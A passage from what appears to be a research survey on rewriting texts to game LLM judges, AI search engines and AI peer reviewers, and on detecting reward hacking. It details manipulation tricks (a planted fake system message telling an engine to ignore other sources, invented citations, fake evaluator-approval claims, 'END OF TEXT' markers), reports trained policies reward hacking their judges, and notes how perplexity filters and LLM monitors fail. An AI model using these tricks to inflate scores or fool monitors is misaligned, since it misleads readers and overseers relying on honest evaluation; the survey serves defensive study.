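The researchers took the preambles trained with Command R+ and had three other judges score Command R7B's answers. The average rose from 7.58 to 8.07 with GPT-3.5, from 6.40 to 6.71 with GPT-4o-mini and from 9.02 to 9.44 with Claude Haiku. The older tricks transferred badly, scoring higher than no attack in only two of the 15 combinations of trick and new judge, both using the supposedly polished draft. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the preambles added 3.5 points out of 100 under the original judge and 1.2 under GPT-4, the latter within the variation between runs.

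Preambles trained for one answering model also worked with others, though usually less well. Those trained for Llama raised Command R7B's score only from 7.29 to 7.40.

A common defence against manipulated text is to look for improbable wording. The researchers measured perplexity in a sliding window of ten tokens, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged at most 5% of normal answers. This filter missed 90% of the answers written with preambles but only 4% of those with the four-word phrase. They also asked 16 machine-learning experts, who knew which attacks were possible, to mark suspicious answers. The experts marked 14% of the preamble answers and 12% of the normal ones. They caught at least 95% of the answers that used each older trick, except padding, which they caught about half the time.

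Detection is hard with this design because any strange language stays in the preamble, which the judge never sees, and an unaltered model writes the answer in its usual fluent prose. When a rewriter produces the final text itself, the judge sees any strange language. The output of Ranganath and Ramesh's detector-evading rewriter, for example, had a perplexity of 149. A developer could avoid this problem by training a small model to write instructions for a large frozen rewriter. However, the experiment measured only whether answers looked manipulated, and a reader can also compare a rewrite with its original.

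### Web pages for AI search engines

An AI search engine retrieves several web pages, writes one answer from them and cites its sources. Wu and colleagues simulated such engines by giving models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic five pages for each query. Their method, AutoGEO, measures a page's visibility mainly by the share of the answer's words that are in sentences citing it, with extra weight for sentences near the beginning. With five pages, the average visibility is about 20%.

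The method first looks for what an engine favours. A language model compares the most and least visible pages for thousands of queries and explains the difference, and further steps condense the explanations into a short list of rules. For Google's Gemini, the rules include stating the main conclusion first, covering the topic fully, citing credible sources and avoiding promotional language. Wu and colleagues then built two rewriters. The larger is Gemini 2.5 Pro with the rules in its prompt. The smaller is a 1.7-billion-parameter model that first imitated 4,976 of the larger one's successful rewrites and then trained with GRPO on the sum of three rewards, each standardised within its group of rewrites:

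- **Visibility:** how prominent the rewritten page is in the engine's answer.
- **Rules:** the share of the rules that the page follows, according to GPT-4o-mini.
- **Meaning:** how many key points of the original the new page supports and how few it contradicts, also according to GPT-4o-mini.

The table shows average visibility with Gemini as the search engine. The third column gives the result for the best of nine simpler prompts, which asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the page more fluent.

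| Type of query | Original page | Best simpler prompt | Small trained rewriter | Large prompted rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 20.2% | 27.8% | 38.5% | 43.8% |
| Mixed questions | 19.4% | 23.7% | 27.1% | 34.9% |
| Shopping | 18.3% | 23.0% | 25.3% | 34.1% |

The small rewriter beat the best simpler prompt by an average of 21% in relative terms, and the large one beat it by 51%. Wu and colleagues' main result, 36%, is the average of the two. The small rewriter's advantage is that it costs about 0.7% as much to run as the large one, excluding the cost of training it.

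Reinforcement learning contributed little of the gain. On research questions, the untrained small model lowered visibility to 18.3%. Training it to imitate the large rewriter raised visibility to 35.7%, and reinforcement learning added the last 2.8 points. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule reward but kept visibility as part of the reward, the final figure was 31.4%, lower than after imitation alone. The rules seem to have given the model a steadier signal than visibility did, perhaps because visibility also depends on the other four pages and on how the engine happens to write its answer. AutoGEO is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn to rewrite for a search engine, but weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does when a search engine supplies the score.

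### Did the search answers stay useful?

Wu and colleagues also graded the engines' answers before and after the small rewriter changed one of the five pages. The table shows the results for research questions on two of the engines, as percentages or scores out of 100.

| Measure | Gemini, before | Gemini, after | Claude, before | Claude, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key points of a reference answer covered | 40.3 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 37.3 |
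| Key points contradicted | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Citations that support their claims | 96.1 | 96.9 | 96.5 | 84.9 |
| Clarity | 60.1 | 61.5 | 60.6 | 61.7 |
| Insight | 51.1 | 52.7 | 46.2 | 48.3 |

They conclude that the engines' answers stayed as useful as before. That fits the Gemini results, but on Claude the share of citations that support their claims fell by almost 12 points. Part of this drop may be a reporting error, because the starting figure of 96.51 also appears in the same column for a different measure. On mixed questions, the share on Claude fell by less than 2 points.

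The test is also not very sensitive. For comparison, Wu and colleagues inserted a fake system message into a page, with an instruction to ignore the other four sources. This raised the page's visibility to 31.2% on Gemini, but coverage of key points fell only from 40.3 to 39.0 and insight from 51.1 to 49.5. If such an obvious attack hardly changes the grades, stable grades are weak evidence that a subtler rewrite does no harm. GPT-4o-mini also supplied two of the three training rewards and did the grading, so a weakness in its judgement could affect both.

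The meaning reward checks that the rewrite keeps the original's key points, but not that the original supports what the rewrite adds. One sample page introduces topics for a five-minute speech on euthanasia and tells students they are lucky to get the assignment. The small rewriter turned the page's opening into an encyclopedia-style summary that defines euthanasia and sets individual autonomy against the sanctity of life. The new version is clearer and probably more useful to a search engine, but it no longer mentions speeches, and its arguments do not come from the original paragraph.

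Some of the rules encourage additions like this. If a page has no citations, the rewriter can satisfy the rule about credible sources only by inventing sources, because it cannot search the web. GPT-4o-mini cannot check whether those sources exist.

### A smaller gain for advertisements

Ho, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rewrite-to-Rank*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite adverts for a two-step recommendation system. The system ranks and retrieves adverts by how close their embeddings are to the user query's, then Gemini 1.5 Pro recommends one or two of them. After a supervised warm-up, they trained the model using PPO with a reward made of three equal parts: the gain in similarity to relevant queries, the lead over competing adverts, and similarity to the original advert.

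With a simple instruction as the prompt, the trained model raised the average reciprocal rank by 0.0073. Reciprocal rank is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, so the gain is tiny. The share of cases in which Gemini used the advert rose by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for prompting alone. Gemini's answers vary from run to run, but the share moved by at most 0.6 points when the adverts were unchanged. When the prompt included two worked examples, the trained model slightly lowered the ranking, while prompting alone still raised it.

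The ranking hardly changed, even though the reward came from the same embedding model that produced it. Gemini, which was not used in training, included the adverts more often. A fixed evaluator is evidently not always easy to exploit. One reason may be that the rewriter had no access to the future queries, and a phrase that brings an advert closer to one query can take it further from another. To check that the rewrites preserved meaning, Ho and colleagues used only embedding similarity, which can miss changed facts.

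### Legitimate adaptation or reward hacking

These gains are measured on different scales, but room for improvement explains some of the differences. Llama's answers already averaged 8.06, and the judge's averages in individual fields never went above 9. A web page that starts with a fifth of an answer can gain much more, but other pages lose what it gains. When the small rewriter raised one page's share to 38.5% on research questions, the combined share of the other four dropped from about 80% to 61%. If the answers did not improve, the rewriting mainly moved attention from one site to another, and the advantage would shrink if every site used the same tool.

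Differences in the rewards explain why some methods transfer to other evaluators better than others. Adv-RM's attacks transferred weakly from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. Its reward penalises any answer that also scores well on the second model, so it selects flaws peculiar to the target. The reward for the preambles had no such penalty, and they seem to exploit a preference for orderly layout that many judges share. AutoGEO's rules overlapped by 79% to 84% between engines, and rules from one engine helped on the others, though less than each engine's own rules. Wu and colleagues tested rules across engines only with the large prompted rewriter.

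A gain that transfers to a new evaluator may still be hacking. The preambles raised scores from four judges but left human ratings unchanged. The policies of Liu and colleagues that fooled GPT-4.1 are a cruder example. The policy trained to win comparisons invented requirements and also scattered markers such as "END OF TEXT" through its answers, apparently so that a judge would treat the text it was grading as finished.

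Protecting the meaning of a rewrite is easier when the developer doesn't want a high score for its own sake. *RePro* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to rephrase web pages as training data for other language models. It rewards quality and, separately, keeping the original's meaning, structure and length. The rewrite of the speech page would probably have earned less under these rewards, because it changed the kind of text. A site owner competing for visibility has less reason to accept such limits.

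Adapting a text to an evaluator can also be the goal. *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewrites documents to suit a particular retrieval system, which makes the system better at finding images and computer code. Success is measured by whether a search returns the right document, so the people searching benefit directly. AutoGEO's rewrites fall somewhere between this and the preambles. Putting the conclusion first and cutting advertising language would help most readers, while an invented source would help only the site owner, and a rise in visibility doesn't show which kind of change caused it.

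## Rewriting by prompting and search alone: tests on AI judges and peer reviewers

Training a rewriter takes computing time and many thousands of scores from the evaluator. If prompting an ordinary model raises the score as much, training brings little except a lower cost per text. Wu and colleagues' results suggest this is possible, since their large prompted rewriter made web pages more visible than their small trained one did. In 2026, several groups tested untrained rewriters against LLM judges and AI peer reviewers. Some rewriters followed a single prompt, while others were part of a search, in which a program requests many versions of a text, has the evaluator score them and builds on the results.

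### Choosing style edits with a bandit algorithm

Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, built a search called BITE around eight edits that earlier research had linked to higher scores from LLM judges, such as padding an answer, adding emojis or making the tone more cheerful. BITE chooses among them with a bandit algorithm, which picks repeatedly from options with unknown payoffs and balances those that have worked against those it has rarely tried. In each round it takes one of the three best versions of the answer so far and applies the edit with the highest value of

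predicted rise in score + α × uncertainty of the prediction

The prediction comes from a linear model of how each edit has performed so far, and α sets how much the algorithm explores. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small model used without further training, makes the edit, and the judge scores the result. A full attack has 25 rounds, each producing one new version to score.

Average gains across five judges ranged from 1.35 to 2.01 points. They were larger when the judge graded one answer at a time from 1 to 9, as in this table. Questions are objective if they have a factual answer and subjective otherwise.

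| Method | AlpacaEval, objective | AlpacaEval, subjective | Arena-Hard, objective | Arena-Hard, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite for clarity and fluency | 1.38 | 0.90 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| The same rewrite, repeated for 25 rounds | 1.86 | 1.09 | 3.02 | 1.66 |
| Randomly chosen edits, 25 rounds | 2.73 | 1.81 | 3.70 | 2.18 |
| BITE, 25 rounds | 2.85 | 1.85 | 3.82 | 2.27 |

Choosing edits at random achieved at least 95% of BITE's gain, so the bandit algorithm contributed very little. The published procedure starts afresh for each question, and 25 rounds allow only about three trials of each edit, too few to learn much from. Most of the gain came from a good list of edits and from keeping the versions that scored well. A single request for a clearer answer achieved about half of the gain. The other three methods could also keep the highest of many grades, so some of their advantage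 over the single rewrite may be luck.

Access to the judge's internals did not help much either. An older attack that uses the judge's gradients gained 1.0 point on one 8-billion-parameter judge after 600 steps, compared with BITE's 1.5. On another, it gained 2.0 points, compared with BITE's 1.9.

Yang, Hooi and colleagues describe the edits as preserving meaning, but two of the edits add false statements. One appends an invented book citation, and the other may add a note that 80% of previous evaluators gave the answer full marks. GPT-5 rated how well each edit kept the meaning on a scale from −1 to 1, giving the invented citation 0.72 and extra padding 1. The average embedding similarity between the first and last versions was still above 0.9.

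### Five tests on AI peer reviewers

An AI peer reviewer is an LLM judge that reads a scientific paper and writes a review with scores. Some conferences have begun official trials of these reviews, which gives authors a reason to tailor their papers to AI reviewers.

Two studies from 2026 changed only a paper's abstract. In Kaneko's *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a model wrote eight paraphrases in each of 32 rounds, after seeing the previous eight and their scores. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, used three prompts. One asked for the same meaning in other words, another for a new abstract based on a summary of the paper, and the third for exaggerated claims.

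The other three groups rewrote whole papers. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) used an agent that read the AI reviews, chose from more than 20 presentation strategies and kept a revision only if the reviews improved. The agent could reframe the introduction, related work and discussion, but not change data, figures or equations. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had one 35-billion-parameter model review papers and edit them in response, for ten rounds. Their constrained version allowed only cosmetic edits.

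Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, used prompting without search. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite papers along six dimensions, such as the boldness of novelty claims and the emphasis on favourable results. Each dimension had a flattering and an unflattering version, and a joint rewrite combined all six flattering ones.

| Study | Papers | AI reviews used per paper | Result | Control for meaning |
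|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko | 128 for each of five conferences | 2,048 | ICLR score rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4 out of 10 | Similarity and fluency filters; three people checked 64 abstracts |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 100 | About 120 per prompt | 38% of 80 rejected papers rose significantly, by an average of 0.88 or 1.31 out of 10 | Automated check, for one of the three prompts |
| Yang, Sha and colleagues | Over 500 | Up to 27 | Average rise of 1.21 out of 10 | Fixed evidence; three people compared 30 pairs |
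| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 | About 10 | 36% rose and 22% fell | A model checked the type of each edit |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 120 | None | Joint rewrite: 0.03 with GPT-5.5, 0.38 with Opus 4.8 | Instructions, plus automated checks on citations, equations and code |

Li, Zhang and colleagues' averages of 0.88 and 1.31 cover only the papers whose scores rose significantly, so the average effect on all papers was smaller. They also report that over 60% of papers scored higher after the best of the three rewrites, but this is weak evidence. If the rewrites were only as good as the original, the best of three would still score higher 75% of the time by chance, ignoring ties. The 38% is more convincing, since chance would produce at most about 15%. On 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, their strongest prompt succeeded with four papers under one reviewer and with one under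 the other, and one success in 20 is about what chance would produce.

A simpler method, which Joachim Baumann and colleagues call "paper laundering", has a model read an AI review of a paper and then rewrite the whole paper once. When Yang, Sha and colleagues repeated it on a subset of their papers, it raised scores by only 0.33 under one Claude reviewer and 0.25 under another. Hatzel and colleagues ran a similar prompt for ten rounds but left out the instructions that might lead to deeper changes. It raised scores for 31% of papers and lowered them for 25%, a difference that did not meet their threshold for significance.

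### Why the gains differ

One likely reason Yang, Sha and colleagues saw much larger gains than Hatzel and colleagues is that their search went back to an earlier version when the score fell. Hatzel and colleagues' editor acted on each review but did not go back. In Yang, Sha and colleagues' comparison, the full system gained 1.53 points under one reviewer, while an agent with the same number of rounds and reviews, but no such filter and a fixed set of strategies, gained 0.90.

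The written advice in a review seems to matter less. Li, Wang and colleagues rewrote papers a second time, either with or without showing the rewriter a review of the first rewrite. Papers rewritten with the review scored 0.04 points lower on average than those rewritten without it.

The number of attempts also affects the gain. Kaneko's method tried 256 abstracts per paper and raised average ICLR scores by one to two points. Yang, Sha and colleagues repeated it with 24 abstracts and gained 0.46 and 0.27 points. The papers and reviewers were also different, so the smaller search may explain only part of the smaller gain.

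The choice of rewriter can determine whether rewriting has any effect. With the same papers, instructions and reviewers, the joint rewrite by Opus 4.8 gained more than ten times as much as the one by GPT-5.5. Kaneko found that reviewers tended to score paraphrases higher when the same model had written them, which may inflate results in experiments where one model both rewrites and reviews. A large gain from one prompted model is therefore weak evidence about prompting in general.

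Regression to the mean also inflates some results. An AI reviewer's scores vary from run to run, so a paper with an unusually low score tends to score higher next time even if nobody changes a word. Kaneko included only papers that AI reviewers had scored below half the maximum. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that their attack worked on more than half of the papers with an initial rating below 4, but on fewer than 30% of those between 4 and 7. Regression could explain some of that difference, although averaging eight reviews per paper should have reduced its effect.

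Hatzel and colleagues measured this variation by reviewing unchanged papers again. Scores rose for 27% of them and fell for 28%. The constrained edits therefore raised scores for only about 9 percentage points more papers than no editing, and lowered them for about 6 points fewer. The edits still had a real effect, but a much smaller one than "36% improved" suggests.

Li, Wang and colleagues compared rewrites that made bolder claims of novelty with rewrites that made more cautious ones. Among papers that GPT-5.5 had originally scored from 1 to 3, the GPT-5.5 rewriter's bolder versions raised the score by 0.58 on average, and its more cautious versions raised it by 0.50. Both kinds helped almost equally, so most of the rise cannot come from the rhetoric. Among papers with high initial scores, both kinds usually lowered the score. Grouping papers by their human scores instead produced no consistent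 trend of this kind.

The researchers compared the two versions of each paper to separate the effect of rhetoric from this drift. Across all reviewers and both rewriters, stressing the favourable evidence raised scores by an average of 0.29, and playing it down lowered them by 0.30. For novelty, the figures were 0.19 and 0.35.

Yang, Sha and colleagues found that repeated reviews of the same paper typically varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so random variation cannot explain all of their average gain of 1.21 points.

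### Clearer writing or gaming

A reviewer should give some credit for clear writing, so a higher score after a rewrite may be deserved. Yang, Sha and colleagues accept this but argue that clarity does not explain most of their gains. Their system kept 49% of the revisions that repositioned a paper against earlier research, compared with 28% of those that included local polishing. In one case, a reviewer criticised a paper for using only two datasets. After the rewrite called them "complementary data regimes", the reviewer listed them as a strength, and the overall score rose from 3 to 6.

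Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, even though only the abstract had changed. By the researchers' measure, the new abstracts were no more fluent than the originals. Better writing should mainly have raised the presentation score.

But some of the rewrites changed what the papers claimed. Three people compared 30 pairs of papers from Yang, Sha and colleagues' experiment without knowing which version was the original. By their ratings, only 20 pairs preserved the scientific content. The experimental setup scored 1.93 out of 2 for preservation, while the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97. A paper's conclusions are part of its content, and stronger claims based on the same evidence can mislead a reader, though the researchers see these results as consistent with unchanged scientific content. Kaneko's abstracts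 did better, averaging 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2 for meaning, about the same as ordinary paraphrases.

In one version of their experiment, Hatzel and colleagues let the editor fabricate evidence. Scores rose for 36% of papers and fell for 28%, a slightly worse result than with cosmetic edits. The editor mostly added to the description of the method and seldom invented results. The researchers suspect that the model's safety training held it back, or that the additions made papers inconsistent. They recommend having people review both the original and edited versions, which would show more directly whether the edits improved the papers.

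### Trained and untrained rewriters

These experiments show that an untrained model can raise scores substantially, particularly when a search keeps the best versions. None of them trained a rewriter, so they do not show whether training would have raised scores further. Studies of trained rewriters include untrained methods for comparison, but the trained and untrained methods usually differ in other ways too. For example, the word-swapping search that beat Roth and colleagues' trained rewriter used many times more queries per text.

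Ranganath and Ramesh's trained rewriter did clearly better than untrained paraphrasing against AI-text detectors, but it lost far more of the meaning and had learned from many more detector scores. In Ho and colleagues' tests on advertisements, prompting alone did better than training once the prompt included worked examples.

Training may help most when the evaluator rewards unusual text that a model would rarely write on request. When a short list of instructions can describe the evaluator's preferences, as with BITE's edits or AutoGEO's rules, prompting can work well.

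Whether training a rewriter or searching takes fewer judge calls depends on how many texts there are to rewrite. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* used up to 128,000 judge calls to train small models that write preambles. BITE would use that many on 5,120 answers, and Kaneko's attack would use them on only 63 papers. If a trained rewriter needs no further calls, it uses fewer in total than each method beyond those points, but a seller with 20 listings would use fewer by searching.

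A fair comparison between search and a trained rewriter would start both from the same small model, use the same frozen evaluator, and allow each the same total number of queries. With 128,000 queries and 5,120 texts, the search could score 25 versions of each text, while the trained rewriter would use all its queries during training on other texts and then rewrite each new text once. A held-out evaluator and human readers would then compare rewrites that had kept the original meaning equally well. Otherwise, a method could win by changing the text more.

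## How over-optimised rewriters and their texts are detected

A developer training a rewriter and the owner of a search engine or LLM judge both want to know whether a high score is deserved, but the developer can find out much more easily. The developer can read thousands of the rewriter's outputs, compare them with the originals, and run extra tests during training. The owner usually sees one finished text, without the original, and does not know who or what wrote it.

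### A sudden jump in accuracy

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes accidental reward hacking that occurred in only one of 16 training runs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer, and the model earned a reward if GPT-4o judged the answer correct. At about step 400, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of questions it never trained on, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%, as judged by GPT-4o.

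Training on one set of questions does not teach a model the facts needed to answer another, so Su suspected an exploit. Su also checked whether each answer contained the reference answer or its main words. The table gives the results for 150 SimpleQA questions.

| | Judge accepts | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| After training | 31.3% | 6.7% |

After training, the judge accepted almost six times as many answers, but the share containing the reference answer had not risen. Of the accepted answers, 85% did not contain it. The 31.3% is far below the 95% on the training curve, and Su does not explain the difference. Word matching also makes mistakes, such as missing a correct answer in unusual wording, but it makes them before training too, so they are unlikely to explain why only the judge's figure rose.

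Su then had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times. It accepted between 32% and 34% each time, which ruled out a lucky run. The answers had gained headings, bullet points and invented sections labelled "Key context". To test whether this layout raised the scores, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to other models' answers without changing their content. The starting model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Layout alone seems to raise scores, although GPT-4o may have corrected some answers while reformatting them. Reformatting the hacked model's answers lowered its score by 4 points on HotpotQA but raised it by 10 on SimpleQA, so its style was not the best possible for both benchmarks.

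Su later switched to a five-line judging prompt and has not seen the problem since. But the problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs, so its absence may have little to do with the new prompt.

### Signals during training

Su noticed the hack because the jump was implausibly large. A slower rise could have looked like progress. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the two curves developers normally watch, the reward and the KL divergence, do not show that quality is falling. Developers often skip a separate evaluation or run it only on the final model.

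Price is the main obstacle to using a stronger judge throughout training. Yang, Guo and colleagues paid 20 times as much per token for their stronger judge as for the training judge, which supplied the reward, so they used the stronger one only at intervals. They also recorded which criteria the training judge marked as met but the stronger judge did not, which helps a developer see what the policy is exploiting.

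Some signs of over-optimisation, such as longer texts and self-praise, are easy to log. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write creative texts from scratch. When an ordinary preference model supplied the reward, the finished model's texts were 45% longer than those of a model trained with a judge that compared pairs of texts. Explanations of how well the text met the request, or praise for it, made up about 22% of the average length, compared with less than 5% for the other model. The figures compare finished models, so they do not show when the growth began. Self-praise is a clearer sign than length, because the reader of a story may benefit from extra length but has no use for self-praise.

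The same experiment shows how a second evaluator can fail. Jia and colleagues saw some of the first model's texts turn into gibberish during training, yet the model got the highest score of any they tested on WritingBench, a public benchmark. A preference model built from their own test data, which agreed well with human ratings, scored it well below the other model.

Developers can also compare two evaluators of similar quality and treat disagreement as a warning. Bukharin and colleagues measured how far two preference models differed on each answer and correlated this with the gold model's rating. The correlation was −0.05 for the starting model's answers and −0.70 for answers from their adversarial policy. Disagreement therefore accounts for about half of the variation in rated quality among the adversarial answers (r² = 0.49) and almost none among the ordinary ones, so it can pick out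 extreme cases but cannot rank normal texts.

An answer counted as adversarial only if the two models' disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting model's average. If disagreement is normally distributed, about one ordinary answer in 40 would also exceed that threshold. Disagreement is probably a weaker signal in an ordinary run, because the adversarial policy was rewarded for causing it. It also can't reveal a trick that fools both models.

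A habit that spreads gradually is hard to see in any single output. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in their judge, so they knew roughly when hacking began in each of six runs. They gave an AI agent the prompts, rubrics, outputs and scores from the training log, but no separate measure of quality. The agent compared early outputs with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often it appeared and narrowed down when it had started. The best version of the agent found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when it began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even when they could see the scores. Because all six runs contained hacking, a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these results.

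In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms by asking off-the-shelf language models to judge about 5,000 outputs from existing collections, some of them hacks and some honest. A typical hack was a recommendation letter stuffed with superlatives because its grader counted positive words. On hacks of style and their honest counterparts, four of the five models that completed the whole test were right 91% to 95% of the time, and the fifth was right 66% of the time. Across all types of output, the models wrongly flagged between 2% and 35% of the honest ones. In a batch of 10,000 outputs with 100 hacks, even the lowest of these rates would produce about 220 false alarms. The models also saw the task, which sometimes revealed how the output would be scored. A platform checking a product description would not have that information.

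*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that reassuring explanations sway LLM monitors, and that these explanations become more common when a policy trains against such a monitor.

### Making a hack readable

Reinforcement learning stores the strategies a model learns in its weights, which nobody can read. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tried to get the same strategies written in English. They kept a 30-billion-parameter model's weights fixed and had a stronger model revise its instructions. At each step, the stronger model saw the current instructions, some of the resulting answers and their rewards, and proposed a new version. The procedure kept the new version if the average reward rose. If the evaluator has a flaw, the highest-reward instructions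 should describe how to exploit it.

In one of the three tasks, the model had to connect two words through common phrases and then list reasons why each link might be invalid. The judge that set the reward also saw this list, so the model got a higher reward when it listed no reasons. The optimised instructions that led to this behaviour often asked for it explicitly, for example by telling the model to assert that every link was valid.

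Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model with reinforcement learning and searched its written reasoning for mentions of the hack. Among models that hacked often, the hack was mentioned more consistently in the optimised instructions than in the reasoning. They then had a language model delete the lines about the hack from the instructions. Hacking and the proxy score fell, while true quality rose. A developer cannot edit a trained rewriter's weights this way.

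Biddulph and Carroll tested only one model on three simple hacks, and in most runs they explicitly told the stronger model to look for exploits. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so the method may miss exploits that training would find. The instructions also need not mention anything the model already does, such as a rewriter's habit of ending every listing with empty praise.

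The method is still attractive for testing the evaluator before training, because reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. It could also complement Lyu and colleagues' exposure calculation, which covers only the tricks a developer has thought to list.

### Perplexity filters

An evaluator's owner has to work from the submitted text. A perplexity filter, which rejects improbable wording, works against strings assembled token by token and might also catch StealthRL's rewrites, which had unusually high perplexity.

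Fluent rewriting lowers a text's perplexity instead of raising it. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing a text to raise its rank in a language model's list, mostly of products. None of the 15 trains a rewriter. Three use the ranking model's gradients to find a string to append, and these multiplied the text's perplexity by between 1.6 and 9. The most effective prompted and search-based edits all lowered perplexity, so a perplexity filter would be less likely to flag the edited descriptions than the originals. The gradient-based strings also raised rank the least, so the filter mainly stopped attacks that hardly worked.

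*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a perplexity filter in a simulated AI search engine on pages rewritten by seven methods, including AutoGEO. The engine used the rewritten page as a source in 50.3% of its answers without the filter and 50.0% with it.

An owner could try rejecting text that is too predictable (text with low perplexity). *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) examined documents optimised to make AI systems give poor answers. In one collection, their perplexity clustered around 12, while honest passages averaged 29 and varied widely. In a collection of financial texts, the optimised documents were also more fluent than the honest ones, but a low-perplexity filter would have penalised the most reliable honest passages. Such a filter could also penalise an honest seller who asked a chatbot to tidy a description. Answers written with the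 trained preambles in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* mostly passed a perplexity filter.

Perplexity measured over a whole text can miss short bursts of nonsense. If a 200-token description has a perplexity of 20 and a seller replaces ten tokens with gibberish whose own perplexity is 5,000, the perplexity of the whole text rises only to about 26. *SCI-Defense* (2026) therefore measures perplexity in windows of ten tokens and uses the highest value, which here could reach 5,000. This can wrongly flag honest listings that contain part numbers or unusual names, since these can look just as improbable.

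### Style and length checks

A word list is the simplest check on style. Nimase and colleagues used a list of 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "best" and "top choice", which flagged 6% of the unedited texts. They also asked a 14-billion-parameter language model whether each text contained material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer, and set its threshold to flag 6% of the unedited texts too. In the table, a rank gain of 1 means moving from last place to first, so 0.1 is about one place in a list of ten.

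| Edit | Word list flags | Language model flags | Rank gain | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String found with gradients (StealthRank) | 54% | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Search using the ranker's replies | 43% | 22% | 0.177 | 0.081 |
| Several improvements combined | 74% | 31% | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| Added statistics | 19% | 74% | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| More authoritative tone | 31% | 10% | 0.083 | 0.043 |

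The word list caught sales talk and the language model caught added statistics, so the two work better together. Often neither detected an authoritative tone. Used together, they would flag about 10% of honest texts, or 1,000 listings in a catalogue of 10,000. A threshold can also fail on unfamiliar goods. One that the researchers set to flag 5% of the originals in four collections flagged 43% of those in a fifth. The researchers told the model behind the search to avoid promotional words, but over 40% of its edits contained one. They did not test edits optimised against the language model that did the flagging. Such edits would probably escape detection more often.

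Rules about layout and length have the same problem. In Su's case, 59% of the hacked model's answers on HotpotQA contained a certain kind of heading, but so did up to 22% of the answers from other runs. A length limit prevents padding, but it also restricts sellers who need more space to explain a complicated product. It doesn't stop a rewriter from replacing useful facts with praise of the same length.

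Attempts to detect rewritten text can also penalise honest writers, because the rewriters imitate them. Li, Shao and colleagues note that statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing are also marks of good content. When they instructed GPT-5.5 to scrutinise sources for possible manipulation, it became warier of sources in general. The share of answers using the rewritten page fell from 45% to 36%, but its use of honest pages also fell, from 90% to 72% of the level when no page had been rewritten.

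### Comparison with the original

A developer always has the original text, and can compare the rewrite with it to detect invented claims that a style filter would miss, such as a five-year guarantee. A platform can do the same if it has an earlier version of the listing or the manufacturer's data. *SCI-Defense* includes a small check of this kind, which looks for star-rating claims that contradict the rating in the product's record.

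A comparison of the original and rewritten texts has to check individual facts, because overall similarity can stay high when facts change. Even a perfect fact check would miss a rewriter that changes only the presentation. Li, Shao and colleagues consider this the normal case for pages rewritten to suit AI search engines, so they regard fact-checking as little protection. Whether such a page deserves its higher rank depends on how much presentation should count.

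False alarms come mainly from honest changes. A seller who extends a guarantee or corrects a wrong measurement will contradict the old listing, so the platform needs an up-to-date record as well as the old text. New sellers have no earlier version to compare against.

If no original exists, an owner could have a model rephrase the submitted text and then score it again. A large drop would suggest that the score depended on particular wording. But Su's reformatting test shows how this could mislead, because rephrasing may add features that the judge rewards and so raise the scores of hacked and honest texts alike. The owner could also score the text with a second evaluator, though StealthRL evaded even detectors it had not trained against.

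### Human readers

People readily notice text that is broken or absurd. Bukharin and colleagues' annotators confirmed that most of the adversarial answers were worse than the alternative, but they saw two answers to the same question side by side, an advantage that an editor checking a single submission doesn't have.

Fluent manipulation is much harder to spot. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, machine-learning experts marked manipulated answers as suspicious hardly more often than normal ones. A flag from such an expert is therefore almost no evidence of manipulation, and roughly one honest writer in eight would be wrongly suspected. A reader could do better by checking the guarantee against the toaster's manual, but a platform with millions of listings has time to check only a small sample this way.

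## Hardening the evaluator and limiting the optimisation

Detecting a hack does not make the evaluator less exploitable. The rewriter's developer can also make the evaluator harder to exploit and limit how strongly the rewriter is optimised against it. The owner of an attacked search engine or LLM judge can only change the evaluator and limit access to it. Nearly all tests of these defences trained models to write from scratch rather than rewrite existing text.

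### Stopping early

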